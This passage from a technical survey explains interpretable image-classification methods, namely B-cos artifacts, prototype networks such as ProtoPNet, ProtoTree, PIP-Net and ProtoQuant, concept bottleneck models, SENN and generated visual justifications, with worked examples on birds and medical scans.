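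The converted networks don't scale their weights to length 1, yet their maps are just as good, so the cosine factor probably does more to align the weights than the limit on length does. A hospital that converted its classifier would still have to test it again, because the further training changes the network, and the maps explain only the retrained network.

### Edges and grid lines

A network without biases can learn a substitute for them. Böhle and colleagues found that in some B-cos networks the edges of the picture, which every photograph has, added a large amount to the score of every class. The networks then used the features of the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps correctly highlighted the edges but gave a reader no information about the object. Subtracting the average map of all classes removed the shared part. The researchers preferred to change the training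 targets so that the ideal score for a wrong class was zero instead of a large negative number, and the maps then highlighted objects.

Strides also leave a visible grid pattern in the maps of B-cos ResNets. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) traces this pattern to aliasing, the effect that makes a finely striped shirt shimmer on television. If a row of values alternates between 1 and 0, a stride of two keeps every second value, which gives either all ones or all zeros depending on where the sampling starts. The grid faithfully reflects this uneven sampling, but a radiologist could mistake it for a feature of the lung.

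The remedy is to use a stride of 1, remove the feature map's finest detail, and then shrink the map. The detail can be removed by blurring (BlurPool) or by cutting out the high frequencies with a Fourier transform (ASAP). On the RSNA chest X-rays, with a ResNet-50, BlurPool made the maps cleaner and raised the overlap between their strongest region and the experts' boxes from 4.7% to 10.6%. But the share of positive evidence inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to 20.1%. If the evidence were spread evenly, that share would be about 12%, because the boxes cover about 12% of the picture.

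### What the pattern means

A drawing of the weights shows the pattern that raised the score, but the reader has to work out what the pattern is. In a B-cos DenseNet-121, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele drew the weights of individual units in a middle layer and looked through 100 images for each unit. Some units responded to wheels, others to eyes or snouts. One responded to watermarks, which were common in a few classes and rare in the rest, so they helped the network classify photographs though they had nothing to do with the objects. The drawings made this shortcut much easier to find, but a person had to recognise the watermarks and count how often they occurred in each class.

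The drawings for whole classes are harder to interpret because the weights resemble the input. A drawing that looks like a husky doesn't show which feature made the difference, and neither does a filter that responds to heads. Subtracting the map for a rival class can help. For a photograph of a ram and a fence, one network gave "ram" and "worm fence" a probability of 49% each, and the difference between the two maps showed which parts supported each class. For two breeds of dog, the evidence for both would lie on the same animal, and a reader would still have to interpret a patch of fur that favoured one breed.

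Some researchers now add other material to help with interpretation. *COMIX* (2025) combines B-cos explanations with prototypes. According to idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), the institute in Saarbrücken where B-cos networks originated has built a separate model that attaches short written labels to parts of an image.

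## Explaining by comparison with training examples

A birdwatcher who can't make sense of a patch of plumage looks for the same patch in a field guide. Some researchers think a network should work in a similar way, by finding that this part of the photograph looks like that part of a known bird. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network on this principle and called it ProtoPNet, for "prototypical part network". (Its lead author is Chaofan Chen. A different Chen led the work on concept whitening, though Cynthia Rudin took part in both.)

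ProtoPNet stores prototypes, each tied to a part of a training photograph, and bases its class scores on how closely parts of a new photograph match these prototypes. A prototype adds a picture of what the network matched the evidence with, whereas an evidence map shows only where the evidence is.

### From patches to points

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary backbone, such as VGG-19 or ResNet-34, followed by two layers of 1 × 1 filters. Together they turn a photograph 224 pixels wide into a 7 × 7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 channels. The channel values at each position form a patch vector $\mathbf{z}_{ij}$, so 49 patch vectors represent the photograph. Each prototype $\mathbf{p}_m$ is a vector of the same length.

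The network computes the squared distance between each prototype and each patch vector, converts the distances to similarities, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. A linear layer then adds up the evidence for each class:

$$g_m = \max_{i,j}\,\log\frac{\lVert \mathbf{z}_{ij}-\mathbf{p}_m\rVert^2+1}{\lVert \mathbf{z}_{ij}-\mathbf{p}_m\rVert^2+\varepsilon}, \qquad s_c = \sum_m w_{c,m}\,g_m.$$

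The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.40, and a perfect match gives 9.21. The logarithm therefore gives close matches much higher scores, so one of them can outweigh several vague resemblances.

Here is an invented example with three prototypes, two from herring gulls and one from a common tern. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

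| Prototype | Species | Closest position in the new photograph | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill with a red spot | Herring gull | Row 2, column 5 | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Grey wing with a black tip | Herring gull | Row 4, column 3 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Red bill | Common tern | Row 2, column 5 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

The herring gull gets 3.93 + 2.40 = 6.33 points and the tern gets 1.10, so the network classifies the bird as a herring gull. The reader sees the new photograph, with a box around the bill, next to the training photograph that the prototype came from. A second pair of pictures shows the same for the wing. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a verbal explanation of this kind for a clay-colored sparrow, whose head and wing bars look like the prototypical ones for its species.

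ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. In one example from Chen and colleagues' paper, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 32.7 points for its own species and 16.9 for the similar red-cockaded woodpecker. Its head had a similarity of 6.499 to one prototype, and multiplying that by the prototype's weight of 1.180 gave 7.669 points. The figure shows only three of the comparisons, which together account for just over half of the 32.7 points.

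*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) adds prototypes to the explanation, starting with the most similar, until the listed ones guarantee the prediction. In the invented example, a reader who knows only that the gull's bill has the highest similarity, 3.93, can't rule out a tie, because the similarity of the tern's prototype could be as high as 3.93 too. Once the reader also knows that the wing comes second with 2.40, the tern can have at most 2.40 points against the gull's 6.33, so the third comparison is unnecessary.

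### A maximum that stays readable

Taking the highest similarity over the whole grid is global max pooling, the step that critics of pooling object to. The linear layer never receives the winning position. But only a weighted sum follows the maximum, so if the program records the winning position, a reader can see exactly which patch vector supplied each term of the class score. The reader doesn't have to work backwards through further layers of filters, as Zeiler and Fergus had to do with their switches.

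The linear layer loses the arrangement of the parts. If the patch vectors for the gull's bill and wing changed places, the score would stay the same, so ProtoPNet does not meet Hinton's demand that a network check how the parts fit together.

The record is also exact only on the 7 × 7 grid. To draw the box, the program enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and finds the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. Like enlarging a class activation map, this assumes that a patch vector mostly reflects the pixels beneath it.

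### Three stages of training

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues train the backbone and the prototypes together, using only class labels. They fix the weights of the linear layer at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. Two terms join the usual classification loss. For $n$ training images, with $P_i$ for the prototypes that belong to the class of image $i$, they are

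$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\mathbf{p}\in P_i}\;\min_{\mathbf{z}}\lVert\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\mathbf{p}\notin P_i}\;\min_{\mathbf{z}}\lVert\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ ranges over the patch vectors of image $i$. The cluster cost is low if every image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation cost is low if all its patches are far from the prototypes of other classes. A prototype for the colour of the sky would do badly on the second term, because gulls and terns both fly.

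After this stage a prototype is still only a list of numbers. Training can give it values that no photograph would produce, so there is no picture to show. An earlier design used a second network to draw its prototypes, but according to Chen and colleagues the drawings were not realistic when it was trained on natural photographs.

The second stage solves this by replacing each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training photograph of the same class. The prototype then equals the vector the backbone computes at one position in one photograph, so the program can show that part of the photograph to illustrate the vector the network uses. This step distinguishes ProtoPNet from the common practice of looking up which images activate a filter most, because those images play no part in the network's computation.

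Moving the prototypes could change the predictions, so Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. If no prototype moves far compared with its distance from the nearest patch, and some further conditions hold, the score of the correct class falls by at most

$$\Delta = m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and no other score rises by more than that. Here $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. A correct prediction is safe if its lead is at least $2\Delta$. With ten prototypes per class, that means a lead of between 14 and 16 points, about as large as the red-bellied woodpecker's lead over its relative. The guarantee therefore covers only very confident predictions. In practice the step does little harm. In ProtoPool, a later design, it changed accuracy by half a percentage point at most.

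The third stage adjusts only the weights of the linear layer. A lasso penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and classes other than their own from −0.5 towards zero. This makes the network less likely to label a bird a tern on the grounds that it doesn't look like a gull. The three stages can then repeat.

### Shorter explanations

Two thousand prototypes are too many to read through. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranges prototypes in a decision tree called the ProtoTree. Each branching point has one prototype. If $d$ is the distance from that prototype to the closest patch vector in the image, the image takes the right-hand branch with probability $e^{-d}$ and the left-hand branch otherwise. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is 0.90 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2.

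During training, every image goes down both branches in these proportions. The probability of reaching an end point, or leaf, is the product of the probabilities along the way, and the prediction is the average of all the leaves' predictions, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. Nauta and colleagues then prune the leaves that hardly favour any class, which left about 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species. Following only the most probable path for each photograph gave the same answer as the full average 99.9% of the time, so an explanation can consist of about eight questions. In one example, the model identifies a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

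One of the tree's prototypes was a green leaf, a shortcut that helped to tell gray catbirds from black terns because most of the terns in the training photographs were surrounded by sky or water. Prototypes near the root were sometimes hard to interpret, probably because a single patch there has to divide all the species into two groups.

Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, object to the tree's use of absent features. The tree could call a bird a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, which is also true of many other species. The objection is fair for a path that consists mostly of absences, but it is weaker for the tanager example, since field guides also mention missing eye stripes once other features have narrowed the choice.

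ProtoPool shortens the list of prototypes by letting species share them. The prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler are both mainly yellow, yet ProtoPNet has to learn yellow feathers separately for each. ProtoPool has a common pool of 202 prototypes and gives each species ten slots to fill from it. At first, every slot is a nearly even mixture of the whole pool. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax gradually concentrates each mixture on a single prototype, and a penalty discourages two slots of one species from choosing the same one. The trained network can show what two species have in common. However, a shared prototype is replaced by the nearest training-image patch from any of the species that use it, so the picture offered as evidence for one warbler may show the other.

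ProtoPool also changes the similarity score. ProtoPNet uses a prototype's maximum similarity across the image, which is just as high when the prototype matches the entire image as when it matches one spot. This allows prototypes for background. ProtoPool subtracts the average similarity from the maximum. A prototype for blue sky with a similarity of 4 at all 49 positions then scores 0 instead of 4, while a prototype for a wing tip with a similarity of 4 at one position and 0 elsewhere scores 3.92.

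### Keeping a prototype to one thing

Using fewer prototypes can make each one less clear. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with cartoons of two children who are happy if the picture contains the sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. Earlier designs reward a network for matching all the happy pictures with the same prototype, so a single prototype may come to stand for both the sun and the dog, the same fault as in a polysemantic filter. A reader who saw the sun next to a dog, with a high similarity score, would be baffled. Nauta and her colleagues on ProtoTree had already noticed that a network's similarity scores can differ from a person's judgement.

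PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. Each channel of the final grid serves as a prototype, and a softmax across the channels makes the values at each position add up to 1, so that a patch has to divide itself among the prototypes. The researchers make two altered versions of every photograph, for example with different colours, which a person would still recognise as the same. If $\mathbf{z}'$ and $\mathbf{z}''$ are the vectors for the same patch in the two versions, the alignment loss is the average over all patches of

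$$-\log(\mathbf{z}'\cdot\mathbf{z}'').$$

With two prototypes, the loss is 0 if both versions give (1, 0), but 0.69 if both give (0.5, 0.5), even though the two vectors are identical. To minimize the loss, the network therefore has to be consistent and assign each patch to a single prototype. Assigning every patch to the same prototype would also minimize it, so a second loss requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of images.

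PIP-Net then learns which prototypes count toward which class. It takes the maximum of each channel over the grid and multiplies it by non-negative weights, most of which end up at zero. With ConvNeXt-Tiny as the backbone, the network for birds used 495 prototypes, but only about four of them supported the predicted species in a typical photograph. In the ten patches that best matched a prototype, the same body part appeared 92% of the time on average, compared with 44% for ProtoPNet. Part of that gain came from the newer backbone, since PIP-Net reached only 63% with a ResNet.

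Because the weights are never negative and no constant is added, a photograph without familiar parts gets a score near zero for every class, and the network can abstain. Nauta and colleagues set the thresholds of a network for cats and dogs so that it accepted 95% of the pet photographs. It then accepted 0.9% of photographs of cars and 12.9% of photographs of birds. However, PIP-Net records only whether a part is present, not how many times it appears, so it could not distinguish two classes that differ only in the number of spots.

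PIP-Net also drops ProtoPNet's second stage. Each prototype is now a channel, illustrated by the training patches that activate it most. The channel contributes to the class score without using any stored training patch.

### Two designs of 2026

Most of these networks are awkward to train. ProtoPool, for instance, is still trained in the same sequence of stages as ProtoPNet, as *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) points out. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to learning features and prototypes at the same time, since the prototypes must describe features that are still changing. They therefore fix the prototypes in advance. Each class is assigned a few channels of the final grid, much as in Farvardin and Chapman's Feature-Align CNN, and each of those channels is a prototype.

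As in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the channels compete at each position, so one patch can't strongly support two prototypes. The network takes the maximum of each channel, records its position and scales the resulting vector to length 1. It then measures the vector's distance to a fixed target for each class, which has equal values in that class's channels and zeros elsewhere. The nearest target belongs to the class whose maxima have the largest sum, so the decision is easy to check by hand. In training, the equal values favor finding several parts over relying on one. For a class with two channels, maxima of (0.9, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the target, while (0.5, 0.5) match it perfectly.

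OPAL trains in a single stage with the ordinary classification loss, which simplifies training. But its prototypes are channel numbers chosen before training, and it doesn't compare the new photograph with any training photograph. Like an evidence map, OPAL shows which parts of the new photograph determined the answer, but a reader has to look at other photographs to find out what each channel responds to.

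*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stored prototypes and freezes the backbone. It first learns a codebook of prototypes, usually about ten times as many as there are classes. It assigns each patch vector to the prototype with the most similar direction, then moves that prototype closer to the vector. A new linear layer with no negative weights then learns to classify from the best match for each prototype. Since the backbone never changes, the method can be added to an existing classifier, and it works at the scale of ImageNet. A user can also switch off a bad prototype without retraining the backbone.

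The codebook ties prototypes to real images less strictly than ProtoPNet does. Each prototype moves towards all the patch vectors assigned to it and ends up near their average, and an average of several wing tips may not match any actual wing tip.

Janusz and colleagues were mainly concerned with stability. In earlier networks, changing an irrelevant part of a photograph could change which prototypes matched. In a test, such changes lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and ProtoQuant's by 1.7, though ProtoQuant had the advantage of a newer backbone. Match strengths still shifted more in this version of ProtoQuant than in TesNet, an older prototype network.

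### From birds to patients, and back to animals

Medical imaging researchers have taken up prototypes quickly. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found 486 studies that use them, the first from 2019. There were 42 in 2023, 79 in 2024 and 129 in 2025, and the totals imply 193 in 2026 by November 7.

Much of this work uses prototypes for purposes other than explanation, such as helping a network learn from a few labelled scans or handle images from a different hospital. Le and colleagues closely examined 101 of the studies, chosen for their new methods, and found that only 26 offered explanations based on image parts or past cases. Only four of those 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful. Routine applications may differ from this sample, but doctors have little evidence so far that the matched pictures show what determined a diagnosis.

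The approach has also spread to vision transformers. A prototype layer needs only a grid of vectors, and a transformer supplies one for each patch of the image. Janusz and colleagues tested ProtoQuant with both convolutional and transformer backbones, and they list several other prototype networks for transformers, including ProtoViT and ProtoPFormer. It is no more certain where the evidence lies in the image with these networks, because each patch's vector can draw on every other patch.

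*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen transformer, DINOv3, to tell male from female gazelles in photographs from automatic cameras. Ecologists need the sex ratio to judge a herd's health. Males have long, heavily ringed horns, but horns are often blurred or hidden in the photographs, so experts also consider the neck and body build.

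A single patch can't capture such a combination, so each prototype here is a set of four to twelve vectors that can match patches anywhere in the picture. The vectors compete, which discourages two of them from matching the same horn. A gazelle in profile may show only one horn, so a vector with nothing to match can drop out instead of matching a bush, but this lowers the prototype's score. The most influential prototypes matched horns, necks and bodies, which an ecologist can check against the photograph.

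## Explaining through named concepts and sentences

A reader shown a matched pair of pictures still has to put the resemblance into words. An ecologist who sees two gazelle necks side by side may assume the network matched their thickness when it matched their colour. Some researchers therefore hold that an explanation has to use terms its reader already knows. For example, radiologists grade knee arthritis by looking for bone spurs and a narrow gap between the bones, so a network that grades knees should base its answer on those features.

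Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network into two stages. The first stage, $g$, predicts a list of concepts from the image $\mathbf{x}$. The second, $f$, predicts the class from that list alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = g(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{\mathbf{c}}).$$

To build a concept bottleneck network, researchers resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one number per concept, and train each number to match labels that people have supplied. The class then depends on the image only through these numbers. Concept whitening also ties channels to named concepts, but its later layers receive whole feature maps instead of one number per concept.

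They tested the design on about 36,000 knee X-rays, for which radiologists had rated ten features. They also tested it on the same collection of 200 bird species as ProtoPNet, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

### Correcting a concept

People can change the list before the second stage uses it. In this invented example, the second stage is a linear layer, and a shadow has fallen across a gull's head:

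| Concept | Network's estimate | Weight for herring gull | Weight for common tern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey wings | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Red spot on bill | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Black cap | 0.7 | −2 | 3 |

The gull scores 0.9 + 0.3 − 1.4 = −0.2 and the tern 0.9 + 0 + 2.1 = 3.0, so the answer is "common tern". A birdwatcher who sees that the black cap is only a shadow changes its value from 0.7 to 0. The gull then scores 1.2 and the tern 0.9, so the answer becomes "herring gull". To make this correction, she only needs to know what a black cap looks like, not which species the bird is.

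This would not work in a network that predicts the concepts and the class separately from a shared layer, because changing a concept there does not affect the class.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the network's estimates with the recorded labels. On the X-rays, graded from 0 to 3 for severity, correcting two of the ten features cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with the birds, but that simulation made the generous assumptions that people never misjudge a feature and that all birds of a species look alike. The second assumption arose because the researchers had given every bird the majority label for its species.

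They corrected the bird features in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the photograph. Later researchers have looked for better ways to choose which concepts to correct. According to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), some also model the correlations between concepts, so correcting one concept can also update the estimates for related ones.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

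Independent training teaches the two stages separately, and the second stage learns from the true concepts. Sequential training teaches the first stage in the same way, then trains the second on the first stage's estimates, so that it can adapt to their errors. Joint training teaches both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(\mathbf{x}_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(\mathbf{x}_i),\, c_{ij}\big)\Big],$$

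where $L_Y$ is the loss for the class $y_i$, $L_C$ is the loss for each concept $c_{ij}$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

| Training | Birds: species wrong | Knees: typical error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Joint training gave the best results on birds of any bottleneck because it can adjust the concepts to suit the classification. That freedom can also make corrections useless. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the X-rays, the concept values drifted from the radiologists' ratings, and replacing them with those ratings slightly increased the error. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the general cause, known as leakage, in which a concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't cover.

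Independent training did slightly worse on the X-rays than the other two methods when no features were corrected, but it did best once all ten were corrected, because its second stage had learned from the features' true values.

For the X-rays, corrections helped more when the second stage was a small three-layer network than when it was a linear layer, and the researchers could not explain why. A linear layer is easier to check, though, because a reader can work out its weighted sum by hand.

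A linear layer also gives each concept the same weight whatever else is in the picture. Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, wanted to predict how beautiful people would find photographs of the British landscape, and a road may add to a scene or spoil it depending on its surroundings. They therefore added a layer that combines concepts into small groups. If $a_j$ is the estimated presence of concept $j$, the presence of group $i$ is

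$$z_i = \prod_j a_j^{G_{ij}},$$

where the weights $G_{ij}$ are never negative and add up to 1 within each group. Suppose a group gives "road" and "trees" a weight of 0.5 each. If both have a presence of 0.9, so does the group. If the presence of trees falls to 0.01, the group's falls to 0.09, whereas an average would still be 0.46. The product works like the word "and", and a reader can still follow it.

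### Weights that depend on the image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had already taken a more flexible approach, in which a concept's weight can differ from one image to the next. They used the term "self-explaining neural network", or SENN, for a network whose score has the form

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(\mathbf{x})\, h_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

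Here $h_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the image, and $\theta_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its weight, which a second neural network computes for that image. With several classes, each concept has a weight for each class. The explanation is the list of concepts with their weights. B-cos networks have a similar form, with pixel values in place of concepts.

The formula does not ensure that the weights are meaningful. If one concept always had the value 1, its weight could be the output of an ordinary network, which would make the whole decision without explaining it. Ji and colleagues argue more generally that unconstrained weights may reflect spurious correlations or complicated interactions between features, which makes the explanations unstable.

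To prevent this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f(\mathbf{x}) - \theta(\mathbf{x})^{T} J_h(\mathbf{x}) \big\rVert.$$

The first term measures how the score changes when the pixels change slightly. The second uses $J_h$, which measures how the concepts change, to give how the score would change if the weights stayed fixed. By the product rule, the difference between the two terms is $\sum_i h_i \nabla\theta_i$, the part of the change that comes from shifting weights.

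If an image has one pixel, $x$, the only concept is the pixel's value, and the score is $x^2$, then a weight of $\theta(x) = x$ gives the right score. At $x = 3$ the weight is 3, so a reader would expect the score to rise by 0.3 if $x$ rose to 3.1, but it rises by 0.61. The true slope is 6 and the slope with a fixed weight is 3, so the penalty is 3. A network that computed $3x$ with a constant weight of 3 would have no penalty, and its weight would correctly predict changes in the score.

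The penalty only slightly reduced accuracy on handwritten digits, from 99.1% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting tried. The explanations were also more stable than those of post-hoc methods. When the researchers added faint noise to a digit, an ordinary network's prediction hardly changed, but several post-hoc explanations of that prediction changed visibly.

SENN learns its concepts without labels for them, by reconstructing each image from a few active concepts. The reader is shown the training images in which each concept is strongest. In the digit network, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s. In a network for small colour photographs, the concepts were mostly dominant colours and stripes. When that network mistook a deer for a ship, the explanation suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer".

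That is a helpful diagnosis, but the researchers came up with the descriptions "diagonal strokes" and "blue background" themselves, because SENN supplies only example images, much as ProtoPNet does. Koh and colleagues tested whether SENN learns a doctor's concepts without being taught them, using a linear layer to predict the ten clinical features from a trained SENN. The typical error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.53 for the bottlenecks. A designer who wants explanations to mention bone spurs therefore has to build that concept into the network.

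### Concepts without hand labels

Labelling thousands of images with a hundred concepts each is expensive, and few collections have such labels. Marcos and colleagues took their labels from a separate collection of scenes. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used no human concept labels. They asked the language model GPT-3 which features help to recognise each class, what usually surrounds it and what broader category it belongs to. A program then removed phrases that were too long or duplicated others. It also removed phrases that nearly repeated a class name, because restating the class does not explain the decision.

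CLIP, the model that matches images with text, takes the place of the human labeller. For every training image and every phrase, it gives a similarity score. Let $p$ be the list of CLIP's scores for one phrase across all the images, and $q$ the list of responses from the unit that is supposed to represent that phrase. After rescaling each list to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, training maximises

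$$\text{sim}(q,p) = \frac{q^{3}\cdot p^{3}}{\lVert q^{3}\rVert\,\lVert p^{3}\rVert},$$

where the cubes apply to each entry separately. An entry two standard deviations above the mean becomes 8, while an entry one above stays at 1, so the unit has to agree with CLIP mainly on the images that seem to show the concept most clearly. The program drops any concept that a unit can't learn well enough. A linear layer with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class then makes the decision.

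Oikarinen and colleagues built the first concept bottleneck to work on ImageNet. It used 4,505 concepts and classified 72% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50 it was built on. The network mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because the concept "a hat" had a value of 2.70. Setting that value to zero corrected the answer. The researchers also changed the last layer permanently, for example by making "a green color" count more towards "grasshopper" and less towards "cricket". Five such edits, which changed ten weights, fixed 38 predictions on other photographs and made 17 correct ones wrong.

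Other designs use very long lists of concepts. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) had GPT-3 write 500 sentences for each class as candidate concepts, then used CLIP to score images against the chosen sentences. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) argues that using up to 10,000 concepts for ImageNet makes the decisions hard to explain.

### How good the automatic concepts are

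A concept's name can be wrong even when the network classifies well. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images with and without a given concept. CLIP failed to rank the images with the concept higher 40–50% of the time, which is little better than chance. CLIP can respond to what usually accompanies a concept, so a bird of a red-headed species may score highly for "red head" even when its head is out of view.

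Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the errors exactly with artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, whose shape, colour and texture they knew. They trained bottlenecks on labels from several image-text models. Then they replaced each trained last layer with the correct rule for assigning classes from concepts, which works only if the concepts are right.

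| Source of concept labels | Concepts right | Classes right with trained last layer | Classes right with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, a quarter of them flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained last layers learned to predict the right class from wrong concepts, which hid the faults. With CLIP's labels, the network almost always identified the object correctly but got nearly half of its listed features wrong. Grounding DINO, a model that finds described objects in pictures, seldom detected the concepts. "Absent" is usually the right answer for any one concept, which probably explains how Grounding DINO could score 85% and still be useless for the correct rule.

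Random mistakes in the concept labels did little harm because they cancel out over many images. Systematic mistakes, such as labelling "boat" wherever there is water, did most of the harm because a unit can learn them as easily as correct labels. Error rates may well be lower for photographs, since these models were trained on photographs and the test used geometric shapes on a white background. But the test shows that high accuracy in predicting classes is no evidence that the concepts are right.

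The language model may also list concepts that a photograph can't show. De Santis, Tong and colleagues' *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) found "warm to the touch" in such lists for photographs of skin lesions. Their method starts instead from what a trained network already detects. A sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses the features as a few active units out of a large set, separates the candidate concepts. GPT-4.1 then compares ten images that activate a unit with ten that don't, and proposes a name for the concept.

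They treat the name as a hypothesis, so they also have GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images per concept and train a new concept layer on those labels. For birds, this layer ranked an image with a concept above an image without it 90% of the time, compared with 62% for a bottleneck that used a language model's list and Grounding DINO's labels. For skin lesions, the figures were 81% and 73%. The test labels also came from machines, so the scores show that the concepts are consistent and learnable, not that their names are correct. Some names for moles referred to skin tone, probably because the example images highlighted the skin around the mole.

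*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) also supports using concepts drawn from the data. It replaced a language model's list of concepts with discovered ones, keeping the rest of the bottleneck and the number of concepts in use the same, and accuracy rose on three image datasets.

A little human labelling can fix much of the rest. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) added human concept labels for 340 randomly chosen images. In one collection, where that was 4.8% of the images, the F1 score for concepts (which reflects both misses and false alarms, and is at best 1) was 0.70, compared with 0.42 for a bottleneck that relied on Grounding DINO. A hospital could label 340 scans, and its doctors would then know that the word "spur" in an explanation had been checked against how they use it.

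### Sentences that report and sentences that justify

People usually explain themselves in sentences rather than lists of concepts. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write sentences such as "this is a black bird with a red eye and a pointy black beak". They distinguished introspective explanations, which describe how the network reached its answer, for instance by naming a filter with a high response, from justifications, which describe visible evidence that fits the answer, such as a western grebe's red eyes. They chose to produce justifications because they considered these more useful to people who know nothing about filters.

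Their system first classifies the bird. A second network then receives the image features and the predicted class $C$, and writes the sentence one word at a time. It learned from descriptions that people had written of each photograph, without being asked to explain anything. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_{0:t}, I, C) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[p(C \mid \tilde{w})\big].$$

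The first term rewards the model for predicting each next word $w_{t+1}$ of a human description from the image $I$, the class and the preceding words. The second rewards generated sentences $\tilde{w}$ from which a separate text classifier can identify the species. "A white bird with grey wings" fits many species and receives a low reward, so the model learns to mention distinguishing marks.

Two experienced birdwatchers ranked the sentences that five models produced for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, where 1 is best. A model that received only the species name, not the photograph, came second with 2.92. Experts can evidently find a sentence convincing even when it only describes what the species looks like.

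Another test shows how much the sentence depends on the label. When the researchers gave the sentence-writing model a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it described a red belly and a blue head, colours that were not in the picture. The classifier had no part in choosing those words. Even when a sentence describes the bird correctly, it doesn't show that the classifier used the features it mentions, such as a red eye.

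A concept bottleneck can produce a sentence that describes the network's computation. For one photograph, Oikarinen and colleagues' network chose "red-headed woodpecker" mainly because of the concept "a red head", helped by the absence of "a rosy breast". A fixed template could turn these concepts into a sentence in which each phrase corresponds to a number in the class score. The sentence would cover only the last step, though, and not how the network decided that the head was red. SENN's terms also describe only its last step, but someone has to name its concepts before a template can use them.

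Medical systems sometimes blur this distinction. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, criticises two networks that diagnose lung nodules and also rate visual attributes such as texture and roundness. Their designers said that the ratings explained the diagnosis, but the two outputs come from separate branches, and nobody had shown that they were related. Elton proposes to measure the connection in the last layer the branches share. If $L_i$ is a value in that layer, $D$ the diagnosis and $A_j$ an attribute, his score is

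$$R(A_j) = \sum_i \text{MI}(L_i, D)\,\text{MI}(L_i, A_j),$$

where MI is mutual information. A score near zero would discredit the explanation. A high score proves less, because a value that records the nodule's size could be related to both the diagnosis and the texture rating even if the diagnosis ignored texture.

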